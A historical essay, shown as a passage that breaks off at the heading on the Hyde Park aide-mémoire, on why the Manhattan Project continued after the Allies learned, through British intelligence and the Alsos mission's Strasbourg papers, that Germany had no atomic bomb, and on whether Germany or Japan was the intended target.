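# Why the Manhattan Project kept going after the German threat disappeared

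## What was the Manhattan Project for?

The Manhattan Project was the programme that built the first atomic bombs. The United States led it, with Britain and Canada as partners, and the US Army ran it from 1942 to 1946. At its peak it directly employed more than 125,000 people at hundreds of sites, and it cost about $2 billion during the war. It began out of fear that Germany, where scientists had discovered the reaction such a bomb depends on, would build one. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The project continued, and on 16 July it set off a test bomb in the New Mexico desert. On 6 and 9 August American aircraft dropped two more on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

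Continuing the project after the end of 1944 was odd only if the bomb was meant to counter a German one, because that threat had gone by then. If the bomb was meant to win the war, there was reason to keep building it until the war ended. The project's leaders seldom said which purpose they had in mind, and most of the people working on it had no way to find out.

### The bombs and the places that made them

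When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus splits in two (fission), releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough material is close together (a "critical mass"), the reaction sustains itself and grows explosively. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting and then turns within days into plutonium, an artificial element that also works in a bomb. The project therefore had two ways to get its explosive. It could separate uranium-235 from natural uranium, which is slow because the two kinds of uranium are chemically identical, or it could breed plutonium in a reactor and extract it chemically.

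The gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 down a barrel into another, so that together they exceed the critical mass. Its designers trusted it enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test, and they had too little uranium for one. Plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb because reactor-made plutonium gives off stray neutrons, which would start the reaction before the two pieces had fully come together and make the bomb fizzle.

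The scientists confirmed this in 1944 and turned to implosion, in which a shell of high explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium to more than twice its normal density. Denser material needs less mass to go critical. The squeeze has to be almost perfectly even, and nobody could be sure it would be, so they tested a bomb in New Mexico under the code name Trinity. In April 1945 Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that he expected an implosion bomb to equal 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT. The Trinity bomb equaled about 20,000 tons.

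Most of the project consisted of factories. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, three kinds of plant, working in sequence, raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 per cent to an average of 84 per cent. At Hanford in Washington State, reactors made plutonium, and a chemical works extracted about 225 grams of it from each ton of fuel. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, or Met Lab, did the early research behind those reactors, and Enrico Fermi's team there ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. Los Alamos, on a remote mesa in New Mexico, designed the bombs. It is the most famous of the four places, but in April 1945 Groves counted about 6,100 people there, compared with about 79,000 builders and operators at Oak Ridge.

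### Who decided

President Franklin Roosevelt headed a short chain of command. From late 1941 he took advice from a policy group of five: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and two scientists turned administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush, an electrical engineer, ran the civilian agency for wartime research. Conant, the president of Harvard, was his closest colleague in the work.

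In September 1942 the policy group set up a smaller Military Policy Committee to supervise the project. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and a general and an admiral sat with them. Groves carried out the committee's decisions, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos under him. From May 1943 Stimson was responsible to the president for the whole project. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about it when he became president on Roosevelt's death on 12 April 1945, and Stimson and Groves briefed him on 25 April.

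Hardly anyone outside this circle had a say. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) points out that the committee included no general or admiral who was fighting the war, and that almost none of those in the field knew the project existed. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, Roosevelt received information on the bomb through Bush and approved a vast programme with no sign of having consulted outsiders. Wellerstein thinks that a more ordinary bureaucratic process, involving more people, could easily have delayed the project or stopped it. Because so few people were involved, very few were in a position to ask, two years later, whether it should go on.

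### The production decision of 1942

Several countries studied fission during the war, but only the United States went on to build the factories for a bomb, and it committed to them in stages. In October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt that a British panel, the MAUD Committee, believed a bomb was feasible. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* recounts that Roosevelt let Bush find out whether one could be built and what it would cost, but kept the decision on production for himself.

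By the following spring, Bush (1942) was writing in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* that "we may be engaged in a race toward realization", but he added that he had no indication of how the enemy programme stood and had taken no definite steps to find out. Two days later, Roosevelt (1942) replied in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* that time was "very much of the essence" and agreed to hand the work to the army, provided it could keep the work absolutely secret.

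In June 1942 Bush and Conant wrote the report that turned research into production. In it they described the plants, the organisation and the likely result. They expected a bomb containing five to ten kilograms of explosive material, equal to several thousand tons of TNT, to be ready by early 1944. They did not indicate what the bomb was for, whether deterrence, a first strike or a demonstration. The closest they came was to suggest that a committee should eventually consider "the military uses of the material", in a passage mainly about research and development for the plants. Roosevelt's scrawled approval on the cover letter does not indicate his purpose either.

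Bush and Conant may not have mentioned using the bomb because they thought it obvious that a country at war would use its weapons. Even so, the omission means that the founding document of the production programme cannot settle the question, and that nobody had to choose between the two purposes to approve it.

In December the Military Policy Committee asked for more money and for full-scale plants, and Roosevelt agreed on the 28th. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, concludes that no single decision created the project. It treats this approval as the inevitable result of earlier ones, because so much was already under way.

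### A deterrent and a weapon

The clearest case for a deterrent came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from Nazism working in Britain. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium-235 than physicists had supposed, and warned that no practical shelter would protect people from one. "The most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb," they wrote, so production should start at once, even if Britain did not intend to attack anyone with a bomb. On this reasoning, a country needs the bomb only while its enemy has one or may get one.

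American versions of the argument were less clear about what the bomb was for. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), Roosevelt approved the first uranium research in October 1939 because he thought the country could not risk letting Hitler alone possess such bombs. In May 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton warned in its *Report of the Uranium Committee* against letting an enemy be the first to put fission to military use. That was a reason to hurry whether the aim was to deter Germany or to bomb it. Similarly, people who spoke of a race could agree that America must build the bomb first without agreeing on what to do with it.

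The other purpose, using the bomb to end the war, is plainer in the papers of the Military Policy Committee. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, which Bush (1942) signed for the committee that December, says the committee's remit covered the manufacture of bombs and also "the plans for their use as a weapon". Its members did worry about Germany, which they thought might be six months or a year ahead, though they conceded that such comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". But when they considered how many bombs to plan for, they reasoned about ending a war. They wanted one very powerful bomb and the ability to follow it with others, and wrote that this might finish the matter if the enemy were already wavering. That condition would not matter if the only aim were to deter Germany from using a bomb of its own. They also judged the project by whether the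 bomb would be ready in time for the war, warning that without top priority for materials and staff, delays might make it not worth continuing "on any basis of war-time use".

The committee also discussed a third consideration in the same report, which was that the reactors that made plutonium might also produce power. It asked whether this work should continue even if the war looked certain to end before a bomb was ready. It leaned towards continuing, because if nations were going to build atomic power plants, and those plants could yield a "super explosive", the United States had to be among them. So by December 1942, when Germany was thought to be ahead, the committee had already written down a reason for part of the work that depended on neither Germany nor the war.

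Stimson (1947) wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that the project had two wartime purposes, to keep Germany from getting the bomb first and to give America a great new instrument for shortening the war. He insisted that the common objective throughout was to be the first to produce the weapon "and use it", and that he never heard the president or any other responsible member of the government suggest otherwise. He was defending the bombings, so he had a strong reason to present the bomb's use as settled policy from the start. Still, his account fits the committee's 1942 report, which predates the bombings and so could not have been written to defend them.

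Wellerstein notes that officials sometimes found it useful to stress the continuity between the bomb programme and the earliest fission research, because fear of the Nazis was easier to justify than what came later. On balance, the papers suggest that by the end of 1942 the men in charge wanted a weapon they could use, and that Germany was their main reason for hurrying.

The scientists put more emphasis on the German threat. Refugees had pressed for the work before most American officials took it seriously. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard helped to draft the letter that Albert Einstein sent to Roosevelt in 1939. Henry Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, lists Szilard and two other Hungarian émigrés, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, among those at the first meeting of the government's Uranium Committee that October. These men knew how good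 the German physicists were and feared that Germany would build a bomb. Many of the scientists who joined later did so out of the same fear. The physicist Nina Byers (2002) observes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that this fear had begun to ease by 1943 because the war had turned against Germany. But superiors who had other aims for the bomb would not have told the scientists who had joined to stop Hitler.

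### Compartmentalisation

Under a security rule called compartmentalisation, each person knew only what his or her own job required. Groves called this "the very heart of security". At Oak Ridge, young women sat at control panels and turned dials to keep a reading steady, without knowing that they were steering streams of uranium atoms. Outside the project, staff avoided words such as "plutonium" and "fission".

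The rule also applied at the top of the government. Groves told Stimson that only seven members of Congress had been told the project's general purpose. Reports to the president went by hand and then came back to Groves, so that one office held all of the most secret papers. As a senator, Truman had asked about the project and accepted a refusal.

Compartmentalisation partly failed as a defence against espionage, since spies still passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. It worked better at keeping questions about the project's purpose away from the staff. Bush and Conant were present when the Military Policy Committee discussed possible targets in May 1943, but the laboratory scientists were not. IEER reports that several leading project scientists interviewed in 1995, including Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, had still never heard of that discussion.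 A scientist could work for years on what he thought was a deterrent while his superiors were planning to use the bomb, without either side having to notice the difference.

### From September 1944 to August 1945

The schedule matters as much as the motives because it determined which enemy would still be fighting when a bomb was ready. In December 1942 the committee saw a good chance of producing bombs by the first half of 1945. Groves at one stage hoped for an implosion bomb in late spring, but technical problems meant that the gun-type bomb, due at the start of August, would be ready first. The War Department's order to the air force, *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945), kept almost exactly to that date. In the table, the Alsos mission is the Allied intelligence unit that followed the armies into Europe to find out how far German atomic research had got.

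| Date | Event | Expected date of the first bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill agree the secret Hyde Park aide-mémoire, which mentions possible use against Japan | Late spring 1945, if implosion works |
| December 1944 | The Alsos mission has enough evidence to conclude that German bomb work is still experimental | Early August 1945 |
| 12 April 1945 | Roosevelt dies and Truman becomes president | Early August |
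| 23 April 1945 | Groves tells Stimson that a German bomb no longer appears possible in this war | About 1 August |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany's surrender takes effect | About 1 August |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test of the implosion bomb | Early August |
| 17 July to 2 August 1945 | Truman, Stalin and the British leaders meet at Potsdam, near Berlin | After about 3 August, in the order of 25 July |
| 6 August 1945 | A gun-type bomb destroys Hiroshima | First bomb used |
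| 9 August 1945 | An implosion bomb destroys much of Nagasaki | Second bomb used |

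## When did the Allies learn that Germany had no bomb?

The heads of the Manhattan Project learned in early December 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to having one. They learned it from papers that American investigators had found in Strasbourg, France. British intelligence officers had suspected as much for about two years but could not prove it. The last serious doubts ended in April 1945, when the Allies captured Germany's uranium, its unfinished reactor and most of its leading nuclear physicists.

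The date matters for judging the project. If the Allies knew in 1942, the Americans built their factories to beat Germany to a bomb it was no longer trying to build, and an ally could have told them so. If the Allies were unsure until April 1945, fear of a German bomb lasted almost until the end of the war with Germany.

### What British intelligence knew

Britain started watching German physicists in April 1940, when the MAUD Committee first met. The committee listed the scientists a German bomb project would need, among them Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist. As Houghton recounts in *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), the British then went through German journals and university course lists to see what these people were working on. They also tracked Germany's supply of nuclear materials. Germany had seized Europe's largest stock of uranium oxide when it occupied Belgium, and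 it was trying to get more heavy water out of a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. Heavy water slows neutrons, which helps a reactor run on natural uranium. Germany therefore had the materials for serious nuclear work, but nobody in London could connect them to a factory.

The historian and journalist Peter Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, argues that the British knew much more than this by mid-1942. Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist who spied for Britain in Berlin, heard that June that Germany would not go ahead with a bomb, because Heisenberg and others had told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that it was unlikely to be ready for this war. Around the same time Reginald Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence, noticed that German journals were printing fission papers from 1940 and 1941 that their authors had held back until early 1942. Jones took this to mean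 that Germany had considered a bomb and given it up. Three German physicists visiting Vemork told the Norwegian resistance that there was no bomb work, and a Norwegian at the plant reported that its heavy water was going to just two addresses, one of them an academic institute. Watson concludes that Churchill's government knew for well over a year that there would be no German bomb and let the Americans keep working without telling them. He thinks the project had gone too far to stop by the time the Americans found out, at the end of 1943.

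The reports were right, but it is too strong to say that the British "knew". British-trained commandos set out to destroy the Vemork plant in November 1942, and the men of the main party died in glider crashes or were killed by the Germans. Groves had pressed for that attack, so Britain may have launched it as a favour to an ally. The second team, which Britain sent in February 1943, is harder to explain if Britain was sure that the heavy water did not matter. Houghton, citing Jones's memoir, writes that for the rest of the war the British kept looking for a link between the scientists, the materials and a large industrial effort. Watson also mentions that many American intelligence officers suspected a German trick, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the British had told them nothing.

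Some evidence suggested that Germany was still working on a bomb. The Germans had the Vemork plant running again about two months after the second raid. In December 1943 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, newly arrived in America by way of Britain, talked to Major Robert Furman, who ran Groves's foreign intelligence day to day. Bohr had met Heisenberg in occupied Copenhagen in 1941. In a letter he wrote after the war but never sent, he recalled coming away with the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Houghton thinks it safe to assume that Bohr told Furman the same thing. His information was two years old by then, but he knew Heisenberg well.

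A frank British report in the summer of 1942 might have slowed the Americans down, but it is much less clear that it would have stopped them. It would have come at a good moment, because Roosevelt had approved production in June but did not approve the full-scale plants until December. The Military Policy Committee still thought in December that Germany might be up to a year ahead. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it difficult to imagine the United States spending so much without credible reports of a German project, which gives Watson's argument some force. But the committee was already planning a weapon to end the war, and Watson himself says that many in London wanted a bomb whatever the Germans were doing.

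British secrecy explains little after January 1944. That month Furman and another of Groves's officers, Major Horace Calvert, went to London to set up an exchange of intelligence, and Calvert stayed on with a desk in the British atomic energy office. The British expected to be the senior partners because they had years of experience and the Americans were beginners. But according to Houghton, Groves meant to take whatever intelligence the British had and share only enough to keep them talking.

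### The Alsos mission

Groves did not trust a mere lack of evidence, because he thought Germany's best prospects lay in plutonium. A German factory on the scale of Oak Ridge should have been hard to miss, but a plutonium project would need a much smaller industrial effort if the builders ignored safety. He expected them to ignore it, reasoning that a government that treated its Jewish citizens as Germany's did would not hesitate to expose them to radiation. Oppenheimer had also warned Furman in September 1943 that the Germans could hide a factory among their other war plants. He suggested testing rivers for radioactivity a few miles downstream of any suspicious site, which the Americans could not do without people on the ground.

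Groves's security chief, John Lansdale, had already proposed sending a team. The army's head of intelligence put the plan to Marshall on 25 September 1943. A small group of scientists and soldiers would follow the troops into Italy and question scientists there about all kinds of military research, so that nobody could tell which kind the Americans cared about. Someone in army intelligence named the mission Alsos. Groves was horrified to learn that this was Greek for "groves", but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) quotes him explaining that he kept the name because changing it would only draw attention.

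Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who commanded the mission, was a counterintelligence officer who had spent the early part of the war hunting Soviet spies around the physics laboratory at Berkeley. His team found almost nothing about fission in southern Italy, and several of its scientists complained that he did not understand what they were looking for. The army kept him but gave the next mission a chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, to choose the targets. Goudsmit was a Dutch-born physicist who had been working on radar, and the Germans had murdered his parents in the Holocaust. He spoke the languages and knew many of the people he would be questioning. He also called himself "expendable", because he had no part in the Manhattan Project and could not reveal its secrets if the Germans caught him.

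Pash entered Paris on 25 August 1944, the day of its liberation, and by that afternoon had found Frédéric Joliot-Curie, France's leading nuclear physicist. Joliot-Curie believed that the Germans had made little progress, but Goudsmit decided that he knew nothing about the work inside Germany. In Brussels the team then learned that a Belgian mining company had shipped more than 1,000 tons of uranium to Germany since 1940, and they could not account for it. Their best lead that autumn was a catalogue from the University of Strasbourg, which the Germans had taken over. It listed three German nuclear physicists on the staff, including Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg.

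### The Strasbourg papers

Pash reached Strasbourg on 25 November and at first found nobody, reporting that "friends there have departed". The next day he bluffed his way into a wing of the city hospital and found the physicist Rudolf Fleischmann and several colleagues hiding in medical clothes. Von Weizsäcker had gone. The prisoners refused to talk, but they and von Weizsäcker had left their papers behind.

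The city fell in November, but Goudsmit did not arrive until 3 December. Accounts of the discovery often date it to November, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* does. Goudsmit and Fred Wardenburg, a DuPont chemist, read the papers by candlelight while the two armies shelled each other across the river, and their report is dated 8 December. Most of what they read was gossip between colleagues, and none of it was in code. One letterhead gave the address and telephone number of Heisenberg's institute, which had moved from Berlin to the small southern town of Hechingen.

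The letters also showed that the Germans had not separated uranium-235 in any useful amount. As late as August 1944 they had only recently started building reactors, were still unsure of the design, and had not achieved a chain reaction, which Fermi's team in Chicago had done in December 1942. In Houghton's account, Goudsmit judged that they were "about as far as we were in 1940". They could not even have made enough radioactive material to use as a poison. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon, and HistoryNet quotes him calling these conclusions "unmistakable".

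Goudsmit had good reason to take the private letters seriously. Von Weizsäcker was close to the centre of German nuclear research, and his correspondents were not writing for Allied readers. Wellerstein (2015), in *When bad history meets bad journalism*, notes that Goudsmit was struck by how little of the work the Germans had kept very secret, and took this as a sign that they had not got very far.

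If the letters were accurate, Germany could not build a bomb before it lost the war. It had neither a plant to separate uranium-235 nor a working reactor to make plutonium. Even with over 100,000 workers and no enemy bombing, the Americans needed more than two and a half years to get from their first chain reaction to a test.

### How long did doubt last?

The letters left room for doubt because they came from one circle of academic physicists, who might not have known about a separate project run by the army or an industrial firm. The missing uranium was also still somewhere in Germany.

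Groves's staff acted as though this was possible. On 18 December Heisenberg gave a lecture in Zurich, in neutral Switzerland. Moe Berg, an American intelligence agent and former baseball player, sat in the audience with a pistol in his pocket. Houghton writes that Furman had ordered him to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. The lecture was about an unrelated area of theoretical physics, and Berg could not follow much of it. At dinner he heard Heisenberg say that Germany had all but lost the war. Afterwards he walked back with Heisenberg, talking physics, and decided not to kill him. Houghton thinks the encounter settled any remaining doubt. That seems too strong, since Berg was no physicist and Heisenberg was unlikely to describe secret weapons work to a stranger. Still, it would have been odd for a government close to an atomic bomb to let its most famous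 nuclear physicist go abroad to lecture.

In January 1945 Groves's analysts were still assessing the question. The Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025) reproduces an appraisal of the German programme and the Strasbourg mission that two of them sent to Furman on 8 January. On 16 March Groves described the Strasbourg findings to General Clayton Bissell, the army's head of intelligence, as the most dependable information so far, but said only that they tended "to confirm our conclusion that the Germans are now behind us". This left open the possibility that Germany was still trying to build a bomb. Groves had not seen the papers himself. In his memoirs, written long after the war, he said more definitely that the German work had still been experimental in late 1944 and that there was little chance of a sudden surprise.

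Preston (2017) argues that the Allies did not know there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered, which is later than most accounts put it. That is true if knowing means being certain, but in December Bush trusted the Strasbourg papers enough to base military advice on them. General Walter Bedell Smith, chief of staff to the Allied supreme commander, Dwight Eisenhower, asked him whether the armies should attack sooner, and accept heavier casualties, to end the war before Germany could use an atomic bomb. Bush recalled in his memoirs that he told Smith there was no need, and that as far as a German bomb was concerned, Eisenhower could take another couple of years.

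Furman had planned to close down the mission's atomic work once it was clear that Germany had made no progress, and on 10 December Goudsmit wrote to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. Instead, the mission got more staff and its own equipment in early 1945. Houghton argues that its main aim had changed to keeping German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands, though he accepts that some people in Washington also wanted to remove any remaining doubt about the Strasbourg evidence.

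The Allies could prove that Germany had no bomb only by accounting for everything it might have used to build one, and Groves came close to saying so. On about 17 April 1945, Lansdale and Pash found some 1,100 tons of uranium ore in broken barrels at a plant near Stassfurt in central Germany. On 23 April, Groves wrote to Marshall that while this ore was hidden under enemy control, the Allies could not rule out that Germany was preparing to use atomic weapons. Its capture, he wrote, "would seem to remove definitely any possibility" of a German bomb in this war.

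### What Germany actually had

The other captures that spring matched what Goudsmit had read in Strasbourg. In Heidelberg, the physicist Walther Bothe told him that the whole German effort consisted of his own group, Heisenberg and ten others, and a few tiny teams elsewhere, one of which was a man and his wife. Bothe had Germany's only working cyclotron, a machine for nuclear experiments, while the United States had about twenty. At Stadtilm in central Germany, the team found a reactor pit in the cellar of an old schoolhouse. Goudsmit thought it was on the scale of "a rather poor university".

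Pash took Haigerloch, near Hechingen, on 23 April, just ahead of the French army. In a cave below a cliff, his men found the reactor that Heisenberg's institute had moved there from Berlin. It had no uranium in it, and the scientists who measured it concluded that it was too small to sustain a chain reaction. Over the next few days the team captured von Weizsäcker, Otto Hahn, whose experiments had led to the discovery of fission, and several others. One of the prisoners showed them where to find the heavy water, which was in an old mill, and the uranium, which was under a field. Goudsmit recovered von Weizsäcker's research papers from a cesspool behind von Weizsäcker's house. By early May the Allies had also captured Heisenberg.

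Germany had a nuclear research programme but no substantial project to build a bomb. Wellerstein, drawing largely on Walker's work, describes a side project concerned mainly with reactors. Its scientists never built a large plant to separate uranium-235, and none of their reactors ever sustained a chain reaction. They did know something about how a bomb would work. In 1942 German army scientists estimated that one would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which was about right, and some of their colleagues later gave a little thought to implosion. Goudsmit believed that Heisenberg never really understood how a bomb would work, but historians have accepted this less readily than his finding that Germany had no bomb.

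Heisenberg disputed that finding for a while. In June 1945 he told a British officer that the documents at the German institutes understated what he and his colleagues had achieved. He was a prisoner hoping to trade ideas with Allied scientists, so he had good reason to exaggerate the work. The British held him and nine others at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. Walker recounts that when news of Hiroshima came on 6 August, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with atoms. The group then argued about whether they could have built a bomb, and whether they had wanted to.

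Those recordings also cast doubt on later claims that Germany secretly tested a nuclear weapon. In the best-known story, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History mentions as an allegation, a team under Kurt Diebner set off some kind of nuclear device at Ohrdruf in central Germany on 4 March 1945. Diebner was one of the ten men at Farm Hall. He once wondered aloud about microphones, so he may have been careful about what he said, but Heisenberg laughed at the idea and the others talked freely. The German historian Rainer Karlsch has used documents to argue that a test took place. Wellerstein takes his work seriously but finds the evidence too thin. Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2024) objects that the Alsos mission didn't properly investigate many relevant people and places. That may be right, but the Americans needed thousands of tons of uranium, very large buildings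 and a great deal of electricity to separate enough uranium-235. Wellerstein writes that "Big programs leave big traces", and nobody has found such traces in Germany.

### Who was told, and when

The news passed through the project's usual restricted channels. The table gives the earliest date that the surviving letters and memoirs support for each person. Marshall and Stimson may well have heard sooner.

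| Who | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| Bush | Early December 1944 | Goudsmit explained the papers to him in person at Vittel in eastern France |
| Bedell Smith, at Eisenhower's headquarters | December 1944 | Bush told him in Paris |
| Groves | December 1944 | A report from Pash and Goudsmit |
| Bissell, head of army intelligence | 16 March 1945 | Groves's guarded letter |
| Marshall | 23 April 1945 | Groves's memorandum on the captured ore |
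| Stimson | 23 April 1945 | Groves's memorandum on the project |

It is uncertain when Roosevelt learned that Germany had no bomb. Bush, his main adviser on the bomb, knew four months before the president died, and it would be strange if Bush had not told him. But Houghton's account of the weeks after Strasbourg doesn't mention anyone telling Roosevelt. The British had for some time thought a German bomb unlikely. They had joined the Alsos mission as junior partners, and British officers helped examine the Haigerloch reactor.

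The scientists building the bomb received no general announcement. At least one person at Los Alamos, a Polish physicist on the British team named Joseph Rotblat, had heard by the end of 1944, and he left. In the Franck Report of June 1945, quoted by Grimm Gallery, a committee of Met Lab scientists in Chicago wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements "to the last day of the European war". They were making a case to the government and may have exaggerated, but some of the people who had most feared a German bomb seem to have kept worrying about it until about six months after Strasbourg.

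Goudsmit, who had never worked on the Manhattan Project, thought of the bomb as a deterrent and assumed that the news would change what the United States did. In the version historians usually repeat, he told an army major who worked with Groves that it was wonderful the Germans had no atom bomb, because now the Americans would not have to use theirs. The major replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it. This is one man's memory of a private conversation, and a major did not make policy, but the story is believable because the major's answer agrees with the Military Policy Committee's report of December 1942.

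Germany was still fighting when he read the papers. Later that December its army launched a large counter-offensive in the west, which held up the Alsos mission for weeks, and Germany did not surrender until 8 May 1945. For those five months the Allies had good reason to believe that there was no German bomb to deter, but Germany was still an enemy they could bomb. Japan did not replace Germany as an atomic rival. Houghton notes that American intelligence had made no great effort to look for a Japanese bomb, because it believed that Japan lacked the uranium, the industry and enough trained physicists to make one.

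## Was the bomb ever meant for Germany?

American leaders seem never to have made a definite plan to drop an atomic bomb on Germany. When they discussed a first target before 1945, they leaned towards Japan. But in 1943 they thought they might have to answer a German bomb with one of their own. If Groves remembered correctly, Roosevelt asked about using an atomic bomb on Germany as late as December 1944.

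Historians disagree about when Japan became the target. Arjun Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, argues that the project's leaders had assumed it would be Japan since May 1943. On that view, the news from Strasbourg could not upset their plans, because they had never intended to bomb Germany. Wellerstein (2013), in *Little boxes of doom*, thinks the discussions in 1943 were too loose to prove this. He believes that between late 1943 and the end of 1944, the bomb changed from a deterrent against Germany into a weapon for first use. If he is right, the project's leaders changed its purpose partway through, and nobody recorded a decision to do so.

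### The meeting of May 1943

The earliest known discussion of a target took place on 5 May 1943, at a meeting of the Military Policy Committee attended by Bush, Conant, Groves, Rear Admiral William Purnell and Major General Wilhelm Styer. The target was one of several items in Groves's notes, which are in the committee's *Minutes of Meetings*. The committee also heard the schedules for the plants, news of the attack on the heavy water plant in Norway and a cover story to be leaked about Los Alamos. They agreed that William Parsons, a navy officer, was the best engineer for Los Alamos.

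The last item was where to use the first bomb. The general view "appeared to be" that the best place was Truk, a harbour north of New Guinea where the Japanese fleet gathered. Styer suggested Tokyo. Someone pointed out that the bomb might not go off, so it should land in water deep enough to make salvage difficult. Groves added that they had picked the Japanese because they "would not be so apt to secure knowledge from it" as the Germans.

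The committee preferred Japan because it feared that German physicists would learn from a dud. A bomb that failed to explode in Germany would have given its design, and the rare material inside it, to the one enemy that seemed able to copy it. Makhijani calls this a form of nuclear deterrence, since the supposed German project made the committee reluctant to use the bomb on Germany, though it also looks like ordinary military caution.

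A similar argument came up in 1944 over the proximity fuse, a radar device that sets off a shell close to its target. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves (1965) recalled that the acting chief of staff would not let the artillery fire it at German trenches because he feared the Japanese would learn how it worked. Bush wanted it used; he accepted that the Germans would eventually find an unexploded round, but thought the war would end before Japan could benefit.

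The committee's reasoning applied only to the first bomb. Once a bomb had worked, a dud would be less likely, and the Germans would know that an atomic bomb was possible. The minutes do not rule out using a later bomb on Germany.

Groves listed the item under "Decisions", which supports Makhijani's case, but his wording describes a leaning more than a decision. The bomb was still more than two years away. Truk was also a purely military target, and by the time a bomb was ready, Allied attacks had cut it off and made it irrelevant.

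### Germany as a target for retaliation

Bush saw Roosevelt on 24 June 1943, seven weeks after the meeting. The State Department's *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting* indicates that he also reported to him on talks with Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. Bush described the conversation afterwards in a note to Conant. Roosevelt asked how the Germans were getting on, and Bush said that nobody really knew and that the Americans might still be behind. Roosevelt then wondered how the enemy would behave if it expected to have a bomb and could stay on the defensive until the bomb was ready.

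They spoke briefly about using the bomb against Japan or the Japanese fleet. Bush tried to explain that the emphasis of the programme "would shift if we had in mind use against Japan" rather than Germany, but did not think he had got the idea across. He did not tell Conant what the shift would involve. Even so, his wording is hard to reconcile with a decision in May, because he chaired the committee and was still talking about use against Japan as a possibility that would change the work.

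In August 1943 the committee was again worried about a German bomb. In its status report of 21 August, which Makhijani quotes, it warned that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war went on too long. America might then have to "stand the first punishing blows" before it could "destroy the enemy", meaning Germany. The committee was thinking of atomic retaliation, so it had not ruled out dropping a bomb there.

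Makhijani's best argument comes from the schedule in the same report. In 1943 the committee hoped for a bomb between the autumn of 1944 and 1 January 1945, and nobody could be sure that Germany would be beaten by then. The Allies also expected heavy losses when they landed in France. A bomb might have been very useful in Europe that winter, yet Makhijani found not even a contingency plan for using one there.

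That gap suggests that nobody in charge was counting on the bomb to defeat Germany. But the committee had no worked-out plan for Japan in 1943 either. Wellerstein dates the first concrete discussion of targets to the spring of 1945, when the Target Committee began to choose Japanese cities.

### The B-29 and the Lancaster

Parsons got the job at Los Alamos, and in the second half of 1943 he chose the B-29 to carry the bomb. It was a new American bomber that could fly 3,000 to 4,000 miles. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, who wrote the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, took the choice as a sign that Japan was already the target, because the air force had never intended the B-29 for Europe.

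Makhijani adds that a suitable British bomber already existed. The Lancaster normally carried 14,000 pounds, and the British modified some to carry a 22,000-pound bomb called the Grand Slam, the heaviest of the war. The B-29's main advantage was range, which mattered much less over Germany than in the Pacific.

The bombs' size could also explain the choice of the B-29. The implosion bomb was about ten feet long and five feet wide and weighed more than five tons. The B-17 and the B-24, the heavy bombers that Americans flew over Germany, could not carry it. Wellerstein thinks the British Lancaster could have carried the gun-type bomb, but he guesses that its bomb bay was too narrow for the implosion bomb. To use one of their own planes, the Americans needed the B-29 whichever country they meant to attack.

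In March 1944 Groves told General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, that the B-29 was the first choice to carry the bombs but that they had to consider the British Lancaster as a reserve. Arnold was displeased and insisted on an American aircraft. By Makhijani's own account, the Lancaster lacked the range for the Pacific, so it was an odd reserve for a project that had settled on Japan. Groves may simply have wanted a plane that could lift the bomb if the B-29 could not be adapted.

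Whatever Parsons had in mind, his choice of the B-29 made Germany a less practical target as time passed. The Americans sent their B-29s to fight Japan, and by late 1944 they had none in Europe.

Heisenberg said after the war that one of Hermann Göring's aides visited him in about July 1944 with a message from Lisbon. The Americans were supposedly threatening to drop an atomic bomb on Dresden within six weeks unless Germany asked for peace. Heisenberg replied that they were very unlikely to have one.

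Wellerstein doubts that the threat was real, since the United States was still a year from having a bomb. He points out that Groves was then sending Germany false messages in the names of captured German agents who had come through Portugal. Groves wanted the American work to look small and academic, and Wellerstein wonders whether someone garbled the message along the way. He admits that the evidence for this is thin.

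### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

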